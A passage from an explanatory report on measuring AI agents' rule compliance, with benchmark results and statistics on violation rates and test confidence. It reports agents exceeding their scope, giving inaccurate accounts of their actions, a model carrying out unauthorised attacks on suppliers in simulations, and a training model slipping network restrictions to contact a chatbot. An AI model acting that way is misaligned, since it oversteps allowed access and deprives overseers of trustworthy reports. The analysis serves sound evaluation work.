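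This is the most direct evidence here that a more capable model can be worse at keeping to its limits, but the published accounts give no failure rates, so the size of the change is unknown. They also do not show whether the model misjudged its scope, lost track of it or knowingly exceeded it. Inaccurate reports from an agent make the cause harder to find, because investigators cannot rely on its explanation. REDAgentBench avoids that problem by counting violations from the services' records instead of the agent's account.

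GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, had the lowest rate of safety failures in ShellBench. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. A low violation rate in household errands is therefore little evidence that an agent will follow rules in a security task, where breaking into other systems may be a way to succeed.

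Barriers outside the model can also fail, because a network block works only if its designers have anticipated every route around it. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to train without internet access, got through a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

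### What a compliance rate implies

Suppose an agent obeys each of 20 rules in 98% of tasks. If its failures are independent, the probability that it obeys all 20 in a given task is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About a third of tasks would then contain at least one violation. To obey all 20 rules in 95% of tasks, the agent would need to obey each rule about 99.74% of the time.

Failures are rarely independent. The agent would obey every rule in 98% of tasks if all the violations happened in the same few difficult tasks, but in only 60% if no two happened in the same task. The 98% compliance figure alone is compatible with any rate between these limits.

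Such clustering can have a large effect in tests of language models. o1-mini satisfied 59.8% of AgentIF's constraints. With 12 constraints per instruction and independent failures, it would have satisfied every constraint in about 0.2% of instructions, but it did so in 26.9%. Part of the gap arises because Qi and colleagues did not count conditional rules whose condition did not apply. In ShellBench, agents met individual safety criteria 94.0% of the time, and the 90 tasks with such criteria have about four each. If failures had been independent, they would have affected about 20% of all attempts, but they affected 15.7%. Ten criteria accounted for 39% of the failures.

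An agent can also follow most rules in a task but almost never follow all of them. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria in a set of office projects, but met all of them in only 3% of tasks. If a single violation matters, testers should measure the share of tasks without any violation directly, rather than calculate it from the average for each rule.

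A perfect test record also leaves some uncertainty. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes 300 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that still gives it a 5% chance of doing so is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that makes 10,000 payments a month could still average up to about 100 violations a month.

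The calculation assumes that each test provides new information. If a tester runs ten scenarios 30 times each, and the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 300 runs provide only as much information as ten tests, and the upper limit rises to about 26%. LARA's results suggest that this is a realistic concern, since no model refused in two of its ten scenarios, however often Aithos repeated them.

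The limit also applies only to rules and situations drawn from the same source as the tests. The agent that visited coloured spheres could have passed 300 tests with a reliable partner and still failed with the first unreliable one. Nobody could have predicted o3's 40.3% rate under pressure with an innocent-sounding tool from its 2.2% rate without pressure. A company can test its agent on a random sample of last year's invoices, but it can't sample the requests that dishonest suppliers will send once they have learned how the agent responds.
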